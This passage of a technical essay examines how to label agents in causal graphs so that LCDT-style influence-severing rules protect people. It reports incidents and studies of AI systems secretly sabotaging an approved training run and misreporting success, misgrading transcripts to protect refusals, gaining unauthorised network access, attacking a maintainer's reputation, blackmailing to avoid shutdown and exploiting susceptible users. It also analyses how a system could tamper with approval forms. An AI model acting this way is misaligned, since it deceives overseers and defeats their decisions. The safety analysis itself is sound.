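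Kenton and colleagues also object that the test is based only on what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe might therefore pass as an agent that wants to stop the water, because the test doesn't cover whether the rock would also stop it in a wider pipe.

The result also depends on the prior weights given to rules and goals. In theory, a tester could consider every computable rule and give shorter programs more weight. But any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose program is only a bounded amount longer, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well, which weakens this limit. The agent explanation then has an unfair advantage, because the time it spends planning is not penalised, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

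### Thermostats and frozen policies

The tests classify a thermostat in three different ways. It is not an agent under the adaptation test, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. It is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally short descriptions. A reliable thermostat scores high on maximum entropy goal-directedness, for the same reason as the relief valve.

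The adaptation test classifies the thermostat as a non-agent. This answer suits a labeller best, since labelling the thermostat an agent would stop an LCDT system from using the heating and protect nobody. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent. In practice, the test's answer can depend on how long the tester waits. A relief valve doesn't adapt to a rebuilt boiler overnight, but the engineers may well replace it at their next inspection.

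A modeller can avoid labelling the thermostat an agent by adding its designers to the graph. The designers adapt their decision to its consequences, and the thermostat follows from that decision by a fixed rule. The agent label then goes to the designers, whom the system could mislead about what to build.

The same issue matters more for trained AI systems. Most reinforcement learning policies would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Orseau and colleagues lean towards treating a similar system, the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an agent. Although the network only maps board positions to moves, a mechanical description of it would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at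 Go" is very short.

If a trained model with fixed weights monitors an LCDT system, the adaptation test does not label the monitor an agent, and the system can plan around it as it could around a simple checking script. The result is less clear for a language model. Its weights may be frozen, but it may act differently when a tester describes new consequences in its prompt. Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity has no neutral solution. A policy that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires the mapping itself to change.

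### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Leaving a variable out of the graph can cause the procedure to classify an object as an agent. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. If the graph contains all three, the procedure classifies the blueprint as a decision and the correctness of the readings as its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer appears to adapt to the scale itself, so the procedure classifies the thermometer as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the procedure classifies the blueprint as the decision and the thermometer as its utility.

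Wrongly labelling a non-agent, such as the thermometer, as an agent can sometimes be useful. In the earlier model, an arrow runs straight from the report to the money, and the manager has no node. If the graph also shows what the money achieves, and the manager cares about this, the money will appear to adapt to its own consequences and be labelled an agent. LCDT will then cut the arrow from the report to the money, which protects the manager even though the model left them out. However, this also prevents the system from planning to affect the money by honest means.

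Maximum entropy goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables the tester treats as possible goals. If those variables include the node's own output, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. If the tester leaves out the variable the node actually optimizes for, the score may be misleadingly low.

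A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the search for that variable easier. If some intermediate variables carry all of a node's influence on a distant goal, the node scores at least as highly on them as on the goal. A tester who suspects a person is working towards a result next year can therefore look for evidence in what the person is trying to bring about this week.

Kenton and colleagues also offer practical rules for choosing variables. The modeller should know how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping. No value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. A summary node for the manager, drawn alongside the nodes for the manager's parts, would break this last rule because its value follows from theirs by definition.

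### Asking a language model

A modeller could avoid experiments by asking a language model which nodes are agents. Some evidence suggests that such models have learned a related distinction, between animate and inanimate things. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models, like people, generally prefer sentences that respect this distinction. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the internal circuits behind the concept of animacy. It also cites research in which people more readily took animate things to be the doers of an action.

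*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) is closer to what a labeller needs. It compares people with models that process both images and text on the Woodward task, a test psychologists developed for infants. People expect an animate agent to move towards the object it prefers, but expect an inanimate object to show no preference and, if anything, to repeat its earlier path. This resembles the adaptation test, except that the observer predicts the adaptation without having to cause it.

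A language model's preference for natural-sounding sentences is weak evidence that it can correctly label the nodes of a causal graph. Animacy also differs from agency. A labeller guided by animacy would probably label any human an agent, even one who behaved mechanically, but might miss a committee, a company or another AI system. These errors differ from those of the formal tests, so a modeller could reasonably use a language model to propose candidates that a test had missed.

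### Agency and openness to manipulation

Kenton and colleagues remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". They don't pursue the point, but it limits how much any test of agency can help a labeller. The manager is worth manipulating because a slanted report raises the probability of approval from 0.4 to 0.9. The adaptation test instead measures whether these probabilities would change if approval had different consequences.

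Suppose the manager has signed reports for years and now does so out of habit. When the company starts docking pay for failed projects, the manager carries on as before. The manager therefore fails the test and isn't labeled an agent, so the system slants its report.

A more attentive manager might notice that glowing reports often come before failures, and start approving them with a probability of only 0.45. This manager passes the test. But the slanted report is now worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5, less than the plain report's 4, so even an ordinary causal planner would report plainly. The ability to adapt is a defence against manipulation, and the test is most likely to miss people who lack that ability.

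Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids this error, because a habitual manager gets the same score as a thoughtful one with the same record. But manipulation can lower the score. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a manager who receives honest reports makes the right choice 80% of the time. This manager scores 0.19 for the goal of funding good projects, the same as the mouse. If a system then slants every report, and the manager approves 90% of projects whether they are good or bad, that score falls to zero. The misled manager scores 0.37 for the system's goal of spending money, so the tester would find little sign of the manager's own goal and clearer signs of the system's.

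An auditor who checks every figure at its source is clearly an agent, but a system gains nothing by slanting a report to that auditor. Many things also respond to influence without being agents. For example, someone can switch off the heating by holding a candle near a thermostat, but this manipulates nobody because it doesn't change anyone's decision.

A failed test is therefore no reason to remove the label from a node that represents a human decision. The tests are more useful for nodes whose nature is unclear, such as software, groups and parts of learned models. Even for these nodes, a modeller should ask separately whether the node has a role in oversight, since a monitor can need a label even if it is not an agent.

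| Test | Typical misses | Typical false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to changed consequences | People acting from habit; agents who never learn of the change; overseers who work by deterrence; monitors with frozen weights | Results of a decision that the graph leaves out; objects that their makers would redesign |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | People with easy tasks or poor information; agents whose goals the tester didn't consider; people whom a system has already misled | Reliable valves and thermostats; any predictable node, if the tester counts its own output as a goal |
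| Agent or device | Agents with few options; agents whose goals are not on the list; agents with lopsided mistakes | Objects that are optimal by accident; controllers whose purpose is easier to describe than their rule |

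## Tracing influence through documents, tools and surroundings

AI systems rarely act on people directly. In the budget example, the system writes a report, and the report influences the manager. The report is a mediating object, meaning a document, tool or piece of the surroundings through which an action reaches an agent. Whether influence through such an object gets past an influence-severing rule depends on which arrow the rule cuts.

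### Direct links and last links

A rule that cuts only arrows running directly from the system's decision to a labelled node would cut nothing here, because the document stands between the system and the manager. The plain and slanted reports would keep their values of 4 and 8, so the system would slant its report even though the manager is correctly labelled. LCDT instead cuts the arrow that enters the manager, which changes the values to 6.5 and 5.5. It still cuts that arrow when there are more objects in between, such as a script that turns the report into an email and another that forwards it.

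A rule could also cut the first arrow, from the system to the document. In his comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman notes that counterfactual oracles work roughly like this. These are question-answering systems designed to choose each answer as if nobody would read it. Cutting the first arrow also protects the manager, but it loses more useful behavior. Suppose the system can add a project code that the manager ignores but a script needs to file the report. Filing is worth 2, and adding the code carries a penalty of 0.5.

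| Arrow that the rule cuts | Report | Project code | System's actual average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only direct arrows to the manager | Slanted | Added | 9.5 |
| Last arrow, from document to manager | Plain | Added | 5.5 |
| First arrow, from system to document | Plain | Left out | 4 |

If the first arrow is cut, the system plans as if it had no effect on the document, so it has no incentive to add the code.

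Holtman suggests another variant that keeps the arrows into the manager's decision but cuts the arrows out of it. The budget then depends on a stand-in that approves with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.65, the two reports are again worth 6.5 and 5.5. Holtman finds this version easier to picture, and the stand-in can use earlier events to make better predictions.

An intermediate object therefore does not defeat LCDT if the graph includes and labels the object's reader. The harder cases involve objects that look like ordinary surroundings.

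### Readers missing from the graph

A system that uses web pages sees a form as a set of boxes and a button that leads to a confirmation message, and it doesn't see who reads the submission. An incident on July 18, 2026 shows how easily a modeller could overlook that reader. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form to indicate that it might have information about a case.

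The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the actions' real-world impact as minimal.

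No influence-severing rule was in use, so the incident illustrates the modelling problem but does not test the remedy. A graph drawn from the page alone would contain the form and the confirmation but no investigator. Adding a labelled investigator would not by itself have stopped the tip. An LCDT system would plan as if the tip could not change what the investigator did, so it would have no reason to mislead the police, but also no reason to withhold the tip. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model submitted the tip to get a response from the police. The false tip was a side effect of completing an example task, and preventing it would require a restriction on submitting forms.

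A system can manipulate a reader its model omits when its payoff depends on that reader. Suppose a system requests a refund worth 10 through a web form. An accurate complaint succeeds with probability 0.3 and an exaggerated one with probability 0.8, and exaggerating costs 1. A model fitted to past requests may have a single arrow from the form to the refund. The accurate complaint is then worth 3 and the exaggerated one 7, so the system exaggerates. If a clerk decides the requests and the modeller adds a labelled node for the clerk, LCDT ignores the complaint's effect on the clerk's decision, and a 50/50 prior over the two complaints gives both a success probability of 0.55. The values become 5.5 and 4.5, and the system writes the accurate complaint. If software decides the requests with no human involved, there is no clerk to add, and LCDT does not stop the system from exaggerating.

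Approval steps can hide a person in the same way. Kenton and colleagues analyse a design in which a human can override each of a system's decisions. Their graph has no node for the human. One arrow runs from the system's decision to an ordinary chance variable, "the decision after any override", and another runs from that variable to the state of the world. They note that the system's best policy generally depends on the override rule. If the human blocks 70% of clearly worded requests but only 20% of vague ones, the system does better by being vague. The diagram is correct for their purpose, but a labeller who looks only for nodes that resemble people would miss the human.

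A description can also be wrong about an entire setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A graph drawn from those instructions would have contained no outside people to label.

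Overlooking the people involved only partly explains this behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Knowing that people are present restrains a system only if it gives that knowledge weight when choosing actions.

### Objects that change what a decision does

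LCDT stops a system from planning to influence a person's choice, but not from planning to change what follows from that choice. In Collman's example, from the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a person must press button A or button B, and the system rewires the buttons to swap their effects. LCDT cuts only the link from the system to the person, not the link from the system to the buttons. The system can therefore plan the rewiring assuming that the person will press the same button as before, with a different result. Unlike burning the kite, rewiring appears to leave the person with every option they had.

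The rule can even encourage a system to tamper in this way. Suppose the manager in the budget example records a decision on an electronic form, which the system can alter, at a cost of 3, to register approval whatever the manager chooses.

| Action | Value to an ordinary causal planner | Value to an LCDT system with a 50/50 prior |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report, form untouched | 4 | 6.5 |
| Slanted report, form untouched | 8 | 5.5 |
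| Plain report, form altered | 7 | 7 |
| Slanted report, form altered | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary planner slants the report and leaves the form alone, while the LCDT system writes an honest report and alters the form. Labelling the manager as an agent rules out persuasion, so tampering becomes the LCDT system's best remaining option. This happens whenever the penalty for altering the form is between 2 and 3.5.

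The prior matters here because the system's and the manager's effects on the budget are not additive. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the plain report, the system expects approval with probability 0.4 and will alter the form at any cost below 6. If it assigns probability 1 to the slanted report, the system will alter the form only at a cost below 1.

Under the definition used here, altering the form is not manipulation because it does not change the manager's decision, but the manager still loses control of the budget.

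Shimi replied to Collman that he had not thought of this situation. He was inclined to call it "myopic defection", in which a system misbehaves without trying to fool anyone. Because the system expects nothing it does to affect an overseer, it has no reason to hide the rewiring, and developers can catch it in training. Collman agreed that the system would not try to hide it, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. Developers would correct only the tampering they noticed, and the rest would remain.

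Collman's answer is stronger for any system that can tamper in many ways. If developers penalise altered forms, the system moves to its next-best option, perhaps changing the script that reads the forms. Each correction removes a method that somebody spotted, so the remaining methods are the ones people find hardest to see. Shimi also acknowledged that LCDT does not address what developers should do after they find a bad incentive.

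In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI models in a simulated research project whose lead had approved a training run that the models objected to. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro put a file of zeros where the training program would load it in place of the approved data. The lead's approval still stood and the run finished normally, but it had none of its intended effect.

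Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so these figures show that the behaviour recurs but can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also reported the run as a success and admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions. Shimi would expect LCDT to remove this deception, because the system would expect to gain nothing by misleading the lead.

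Access controls also enforce people's decisions. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The owner of such data has already decided who may have it, and a system that bypasses the restriction defeats that decision without changing it. LCDT has no link to cut between the system's decision and the owner's, because the owner decided first.

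A modeller could protect the manager by also putting an agent label on the recorded decision. Altering the form would then cost 3 and appear to achieve nothing. But repairing a faulty form would also appear to achieve nothing, which is the usual drawback of a deliberately false label. Labelling everything that depends on a human decision would leave an LCDT system able to plan very little, since the budget depends on the manager, as do the staff and equipment it pays for. It is usually simpler to deny the system write access to the form.

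### Models that carry people's responses

An object can hold a record of how people react to influence, and a system that optimises against this record may exploit those reactions even when no path from its actions to its reward passes through a person. The clearest example is the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. In its graph, the recommended post influences the user's opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks, so the graphical test finds no incentive to control the opinions.

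As Kenton and colleagues warn, this reassurance fails if developers train the user model on past clicks. Suppose the recommender can show a calm post or a heated one. Users click on the calm post with probability 0.3. The heated post stirs them up, and they click on it with probability 0.5. Without that effect, the probability would be only 0.2. The user model learns 0.3 and 0.5, so the recommender shows the heated post.

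Now suppose users stop getting stirred up. New data show click rates of 0.3 and 0.2, developers retrain the user model, and the recommender switches to the calm post. Its policy has changed because people's susceptibility changed. In a graph with mechanism nodes, a path of arrows runs from the rule for how posts affect opinions, through the rule that produces predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret such a path as goal-directed influence on the user, even though the original graph shows none.

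Agent labels do not solve this. If the modeller labels the influenced opinions as an agent, LCDT cuts an arrow that had no effect on the scores, so the posts still score 0.3 and 0.5. If the modeller labels the predicted clicks instead, every post scores the same and the recommender has no basis for choosing between them.

Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different user model in mind, which predicts what users would click if their opinions had not changed. The calm post would then score 0.3 and the heated one 0.2, so the recommender would show the calm one. But ordinary click data include few people who saw the heated post and kept their original opinions, so developers would have to estimate its score. Armstrong and Gorman's game designers had the same gap in their data, because they had no players who could use a mace but did not want one.

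The recommender tracks changes in its users only through retraining. Between retrainings its user model is fixed, so it would go on showing heated posts even if nobody reacted to them any more. As with frozen policies, the adaptation belongs to the system together with the process that updates it, so a modeller who draws only one round of recommendations will not see it. Kenton and colleagues offer this as an analysis of a diagram, without an experiment.

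The same structure appears wherever a learned model replaces a person's judgement. If the budget system earned its reward from a program trained to predict the manager's approvals, the program would predict 0.4 for plain reports and 0.9 for slanted ones. The system would learn to slant its reports even though the manager has no influence on the reward in the graph. Reward models, which developers train on human ratings and then use in place of the raters, raise the same concern.

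### Tools that contain or relay agents

Developers now often use language models to grade, filter or summarise other systems' work. In a causal graph, such a judge looks like a measuring instrument that takes in a transcript and outputs a label. Lynch and colleagues tested whether judge models behave this way by giving them 18 transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help maintain a surveillance programme. The judges had to say whether the system had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

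The researchers changed only the part of the judge's prompt about how its answer would be used. In one version, developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse. In another, they would use transcripts marked "compliant" in training instead, which would strengthen refusals.

| Judge | Wrong answers when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong answers when the consequence was reversed |
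|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and correct answers were identical in both versions, so the judges were responding to the consequences of their answers. The adaptation test checks for this behaviour, so a modeller who drew one of these judges as a sensor would have missed an agent.

Judges from other companies had much lower error rates in the first version, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so this does not show that other judges are generally reliable. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a usable answer in three-quarters of cases. A modeller who tests a judge under one set of instructions cannot assume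 the result holds under another.

The judge in the experiment can also influence other agents indirectly, because its answer goes into a training set that shapes a future model, and that model makes decisions. LCDT would remove the judge's incentive to misreport in order to affect the future model only if the judge's planning graph included that model and labeled it as an agent. If the graph ended at the training set, the incentive would remain.

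A tool can also serve an agent's aims without containing an agent. Suppose a supplier writes a filter that rejects any incoming report mentioning a competitor. The filter follows a fixed rule and fails every test of agency. If the budget system earns a reward of 2 for each report the filter accepts, the system will stop mentioning the competitor, and the manager will receive reports that favour the supplier. LCDT cuts the link to the manager, but this makes no difference because the system's reward comes from the filter.

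The simple reward function described earlier, which a hostile agent uses to reward 1,000 simulated copies of an LCDT system, is an extreme version of this. Suppose the system considers itself equally likely to be the real one or any of the copies. An action that the hostile agent favours earns r in each simulation and loses v in reality. The system prefers that action when

1000r > v,

so to outweigh a real loss of 10, the hostile agent needs to offer only a little more than 0.01 per simulation. More labels would not help, because the hostile agent acts before the system does and the system is not trying to influence it. The commenter who raised the problem suggested changing the system's beliefs about whether it is in a simulation, or using a different decision theory.

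### Public posts and shared files

Several incidents from 2026 involved objects with more than one reader. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent it was testing had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. According to SC Media, a man warned the project's maintainer, and the agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, used a second account to post a comment discrediting the man.

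The agent could use the code change to persuade the maintainer to accept it, or the comment to persuade them to ignore the warning. A rule that cut only the link from the code change to the maintainer would have left the agent able to influence the maintainer through the comment. LCDT would cut both links, provided the maintainer was labelled as an agent, because both end at the maintainer.

AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two security challenges, with no known harm. It describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The testers had switched off the models' usual safety filters, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

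Public writing can also reach a decision-maker through other people. Lynch and colleagues describe how a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. If this maintainer were the only person labelled as an agent, LCDT would cut the links to him from the article and from its readers. But if the article could lead a second, unlabelled maintainer to accept the code, the agent would still have a reason to publish it. Lynch and colleagues also describe their 2025 simulations, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Blackmail is easier for a modeller to anticipate, because the threat goes directly to the person whose decision matters.

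Some AI systems read files that they can also edit. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a shared chat server and long-term storage for two weeks in February 2026, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent could edit the text files that held its instructions and long-term memory, and the software fed the instruction files back to the agent on every turn. An agent that changed its instructions therefore influenced its own later decisions, which LCDT treats as another agent's. A modeller who drew the file as storage, with no arrow to those later decisions, would leave this influence out of the graph.

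In the same study, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and some agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent reset its email account to protect a secret and lost access to its mail. The results show that these paths carry influence in practice. Shapira and colleagues did not set out to measure how often such failures occur, and they make no claims about what the agents intended.

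### A checklist for tracing paths

A modeller can look for such paths by starting from what the system can change and working outwards.

1. List everything the system can write, send, edit, run or delete. Include logs, file names, memory files and its own instructions.
2. Check the list against records of what the system has done. AISI discovered its incident because security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network.
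3. For each item, find out who or what uses it next, and repeat the question for each new item. Ask the people who run a form or mailbox, since the page itself will not show who reads it.
4. Wherever an arrow runs from an object straight to a payoff, find out what produces the payoff. If a person does, add the person and the label.
5. For each labelled person, list whatever carries out their decisions, such as buttons, scripts, queues and access controls. Check whether the system can alter any of it.
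6. For each learned component, find out whose behaviour it was trained on, when developers retrain it, and whether its output changes when its consequences do.
7. For each fixed rule, find out who wrote it, who can change it, and whether it has a role in oversight.
8. Delete the labelled nodes and follow the arrows that remain from the system's decision to its utility. Decide whether each surviving path is acceptable.

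Anthropic's search for its security incidents shows how beliefs about access can limit the second step. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts, including the one that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of access and reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, but found no further case as serious.

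The table applies the checklist to a more realistic version of the budget system, with labels on the manager and on the system's own later decisions.

| Path from the system to its reward | What LCDT does | What the modeller still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Report → summarising program → manager → budget | Cuts the link into the manager | Check whether the program affects the reward by another route |
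| Memory file → later decision → report → manager → budget | Cuts the links into the later decision and the manager | Make sure the graph shows that the system rereads the file |
| Expense form → payment | Nothing | Find out whether a clerk approves payments, and add a label if so |
| Approval form → budget | Nothing | Remove the system's access to the form |
| Report → predicted approval → reward | Nothing | Change how developers train the predictor |

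The last three paths contain no labelled node, so all three will turn up in the eighth step. Only the expense form may need a new label. The approval form and the predictor need changes to the system's access and training, because no person is missing from either path.

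## Deciding how readily to label

Tests of agency rarely settle a doubtful case. At best they give the modeller a probability that a trained monitor or a pricing program is an agent, and the modeller must decide how high this probability has to be before adding a label. Let p be the probability that the node is an agent, M the cost of missing an agent there, and F the cost of a false label. Leaving the node unlabelled costs p × M on average, while labelling it costs (1 − p) × F. Labelling is therefore better when

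p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

M is the harm from a miss minus the ability that a correct label would have removed. In the test-suite example, the loss from a false label was 2.5. If M were 100 for an agent in that position, the modeller should label the node whenever p is above 2.5 / 102.5, or about 2.4%.

With a threshold this low, a failed test is seldom enough to justify leaving off a label. Suppose a modeller starts at 10% and runs a test that detects 70% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of non-agents. If the node fails the test, the probability that it is an agent is still

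(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.4%,

so the modeller should label it. A second, independent failure would lower the figure to 1.1%, but two tests that both miss people who act from habit are not independent.

The threshold depends on what the system uses the node for. In the table, the loss from a miss is still 100, and oiling the relief valve is assumed to reduce the risk of an accident as much as the warning did for the technician.

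| Node | Cost of a false label | Label if agency is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Printer that the system has no reason to use | 0 | 0% |
| Test suite | 2.5 | 2.4% |
| Relief valve, accident costs 100 | 7.9 | 7.3% |
| Relief valve, accident costs 1,000 | 79.9 | 44% |

### How misses add up

The rule treats each node separately, but a system may deal with many people. If a modeller misses each agent with probability 2%, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 50 agents is

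1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the modeller would have to miss each agent no more than about 0.1% of the time.

Labelling errors often have a common cause. A modeller who forgets that web forms have readers will miss every clerk in the graph. In the extreme case, the modeller misses all 50 agents with probability 2% and otherwise misses none, so the chance of at least one miss is only 2%. But a common error can be much more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose the 50 agents hold equal shares of the budget and all read the same report. Slanting the report becomes worthwhile once missed agents hold more than 0.2 of the value, so the modeller would have to miss at least 11 of them. The chance of this is 2% with the common error, compared with less than one in 100 million with independent errors.

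A modeller also can't simply add the losses from separate errors. Suppose two doubtful nodes each hold 15% of the value. Failing to label one would not make slanting worthwhile, so a modeller who considers them one at a time sets M to zero and labels neither. But the two nodes together hold 30%, which is enough for the system to slant its report. False labels can combine in the same way. If two test suites do the same job, falsely labelling one loses nothing because the system can use the other, but falsely labelling both loses 2.5. The modeller should therefore compare whole sets of labels, at least for nodes that one action can reach or that can substitute for each other.

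### How an optimiser finds the missed agent

Average accuracy overstates safety because the system can choose whom to influence. Suppose 50 managers each control a separate budget worth 10, and the system can send one report to one manager. Managers who receive nothing refuse. The modeller labels 49 of the 50 managers.

LCDT cuts the links to the labelled managers, so writing to any of them appears to achieve nothing. Sending the missed manager a plain report appears to add 4, and sending a slanted one appears to add 9 − 1 = 8. The system therefore always sends the missed manager a slanted report, so every report it sends is manipulative even though the labels are 98% accurate. Without any labels, the system would still slant every report, but it would have no reason to prefer this manager to the others.

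Trained systems can find a small group of susceptible people without being told who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as substance abuse with the model. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating other users appropriately.

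No influence-severing rule was in use, and the 2% were susceptible users rather than missed agents. But a system with imperfect labels has a similar reason to treat people differently, since it can gain by influencing only some of them. At least 98% of randomly sampled conversations would look fine to an evaluator. When estimating M, a modeller should therefore consider the missed agent the system could gain most by exploiting, because an average over all agents would be too low.

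### Why labelling everything is not cautious

These arguments all favour adding labels, but labelling everything would not make a system safe. An LCDT agent ignores harm that passes through a labelled node, so the thresholds for the relief valve are much higher than those for the test suite. Falsely labelling the valve makes an accident more likely, and the more serious the accident, the more certain the modeller should be that the valve is an agent before labelling it.

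If every node except the utility had a label, the system would consider only the direct effects of its actions on its utility, such as the effort they take. It would do whatever was easiest, which would often mean doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe for a system that writes reports but not for one that oils valves or posts warnings. Collman's objection about small gains and large harms would then apply to harm of every kind.

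If wrongly labelling a doubtful node and wrongly leaving it unlabelled would both lose many points, the modeller may need a different remedy. At the threshold of 2.4%, labelling the test suite and leaving it unlabelled each lose about 2.4 points on average, so the modeller should be willing to give up as many as 2.4 points for a perfect test. For the valve with the 1,000-point accident, the same calculation gives about 44 points. In that case, the modeller may lose fewer points by having somebody else oil the valve, so that a label no longer removes anything useful.

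### Graded labels

A designer could try to avoid the choice by cutting influence in proportion to the probability that a node is an agent. If the modeller gives the manager a probability a of being an agent, the system would predict approval by giving weight a to the estimate with the link cut and weight 1 − a to the estimate with the link intact.

With a at 60%, the two reports in the budget example are worth

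plain: 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.5

slanted: 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.5.

The system slants the report to somebody it considers more likely than not to be an agent. In general, slanting now appears to raise the chance of approval by 0.5 × (1 − a), which is worth 5(1 − a), and it still costs 1. It stops paying only when

5(1 − a) ≤ 1, that is, when a ≥ 0.8.

So the modeller has to be at least 80% sure that the manager is an agent before the graded label protects the manager. With an ordinary label and the costs above, a 2.4% probability that the manager is an agent is enough.

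If the penalty for slanting were only 0.1, the modeller would have to be 98% sure to remove the system's incentive to slant. With no penalty, the modeller would have to be certain. A graded label reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose 50 managers receive separate reports, the penalty for slanting each one is 0.1, and the modeller is 95% sure about each manager. Slanting appears to gain 0.25 per report, which is more than the penalty, so the system slants all 50, whereas ordinary labels would have protected every manager.

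Graded labels work better for tools. Running the test suite appears worthwhile as long as 3.5(1 − a) is greater than 1, so the system keeps running it until the modeller is about 71% sure that the suite is an agent. But the calculation can't distinguish a useful tool from a person who is easy to sway, so grading preserves manipulation as well as useful influence.

Designers could also penalise the system for influencing a node, with a larger penalty the more likely the node is to be an agent. This changes what the system aims for. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish a system that does not intend to affect something from one that tries to keep it constant. Depending on how designers measured influence, a penalty could give the system a reason to keep the manager's opinion fixed, even when the manager would have changed it for good reasons.

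### Copying the human habit of seeing agents

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the system to imitate how humans use the intentional stance, which means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. People tend to see agents where there are none, so Shimi and Hubinger expect a system that copied this habit to err towards labelling nodes as agents. They offer the idea tentatively, in a single sentence, and report no test of it.

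The cost rule supports the direction of this bias. If a miss is 40 times as bad as a false label, catching one more person is worth mistaking 20 more ordinary tools for agents, because the 20 false labels together are half as bad as one miss.

But the habit helps only if people see too many agents in the places where modellers are likely to miss them. People may say that a car refuses to start, yet overlook the clerk who processes a web form, because the car's behaviour is conspicuous and the clerk is out of sight. A system that copied this habit could label many non-agents as agents and still miss the clerk.

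How people talk about agency is also a poor guide to what they would protect. Someone who says a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer still turns the dial without hesitation. A labeller trained on such remarks would wrongly label the thermostat an agent. Designers could instead ask people which things it would be wrong for the system to steer towards its goal. The resulting labels would be more useful, but they would no longer be labels of agency.

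### Labelling what is delicate

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective already takes this approach, because it protects delicate states whether or not they are agents. Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons a reward for such a state might be hard to specify. There may be no ethical ranking of the outcomes, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The system may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid acting on the state, or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

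By this standard, a market price can be delicate even though it is not an agent, because deliberately moving it may be illegal. The manager who signs from habit and the monitor with frozen weights can also be delicate, so the designer can protect them although they fail the adaptation test.

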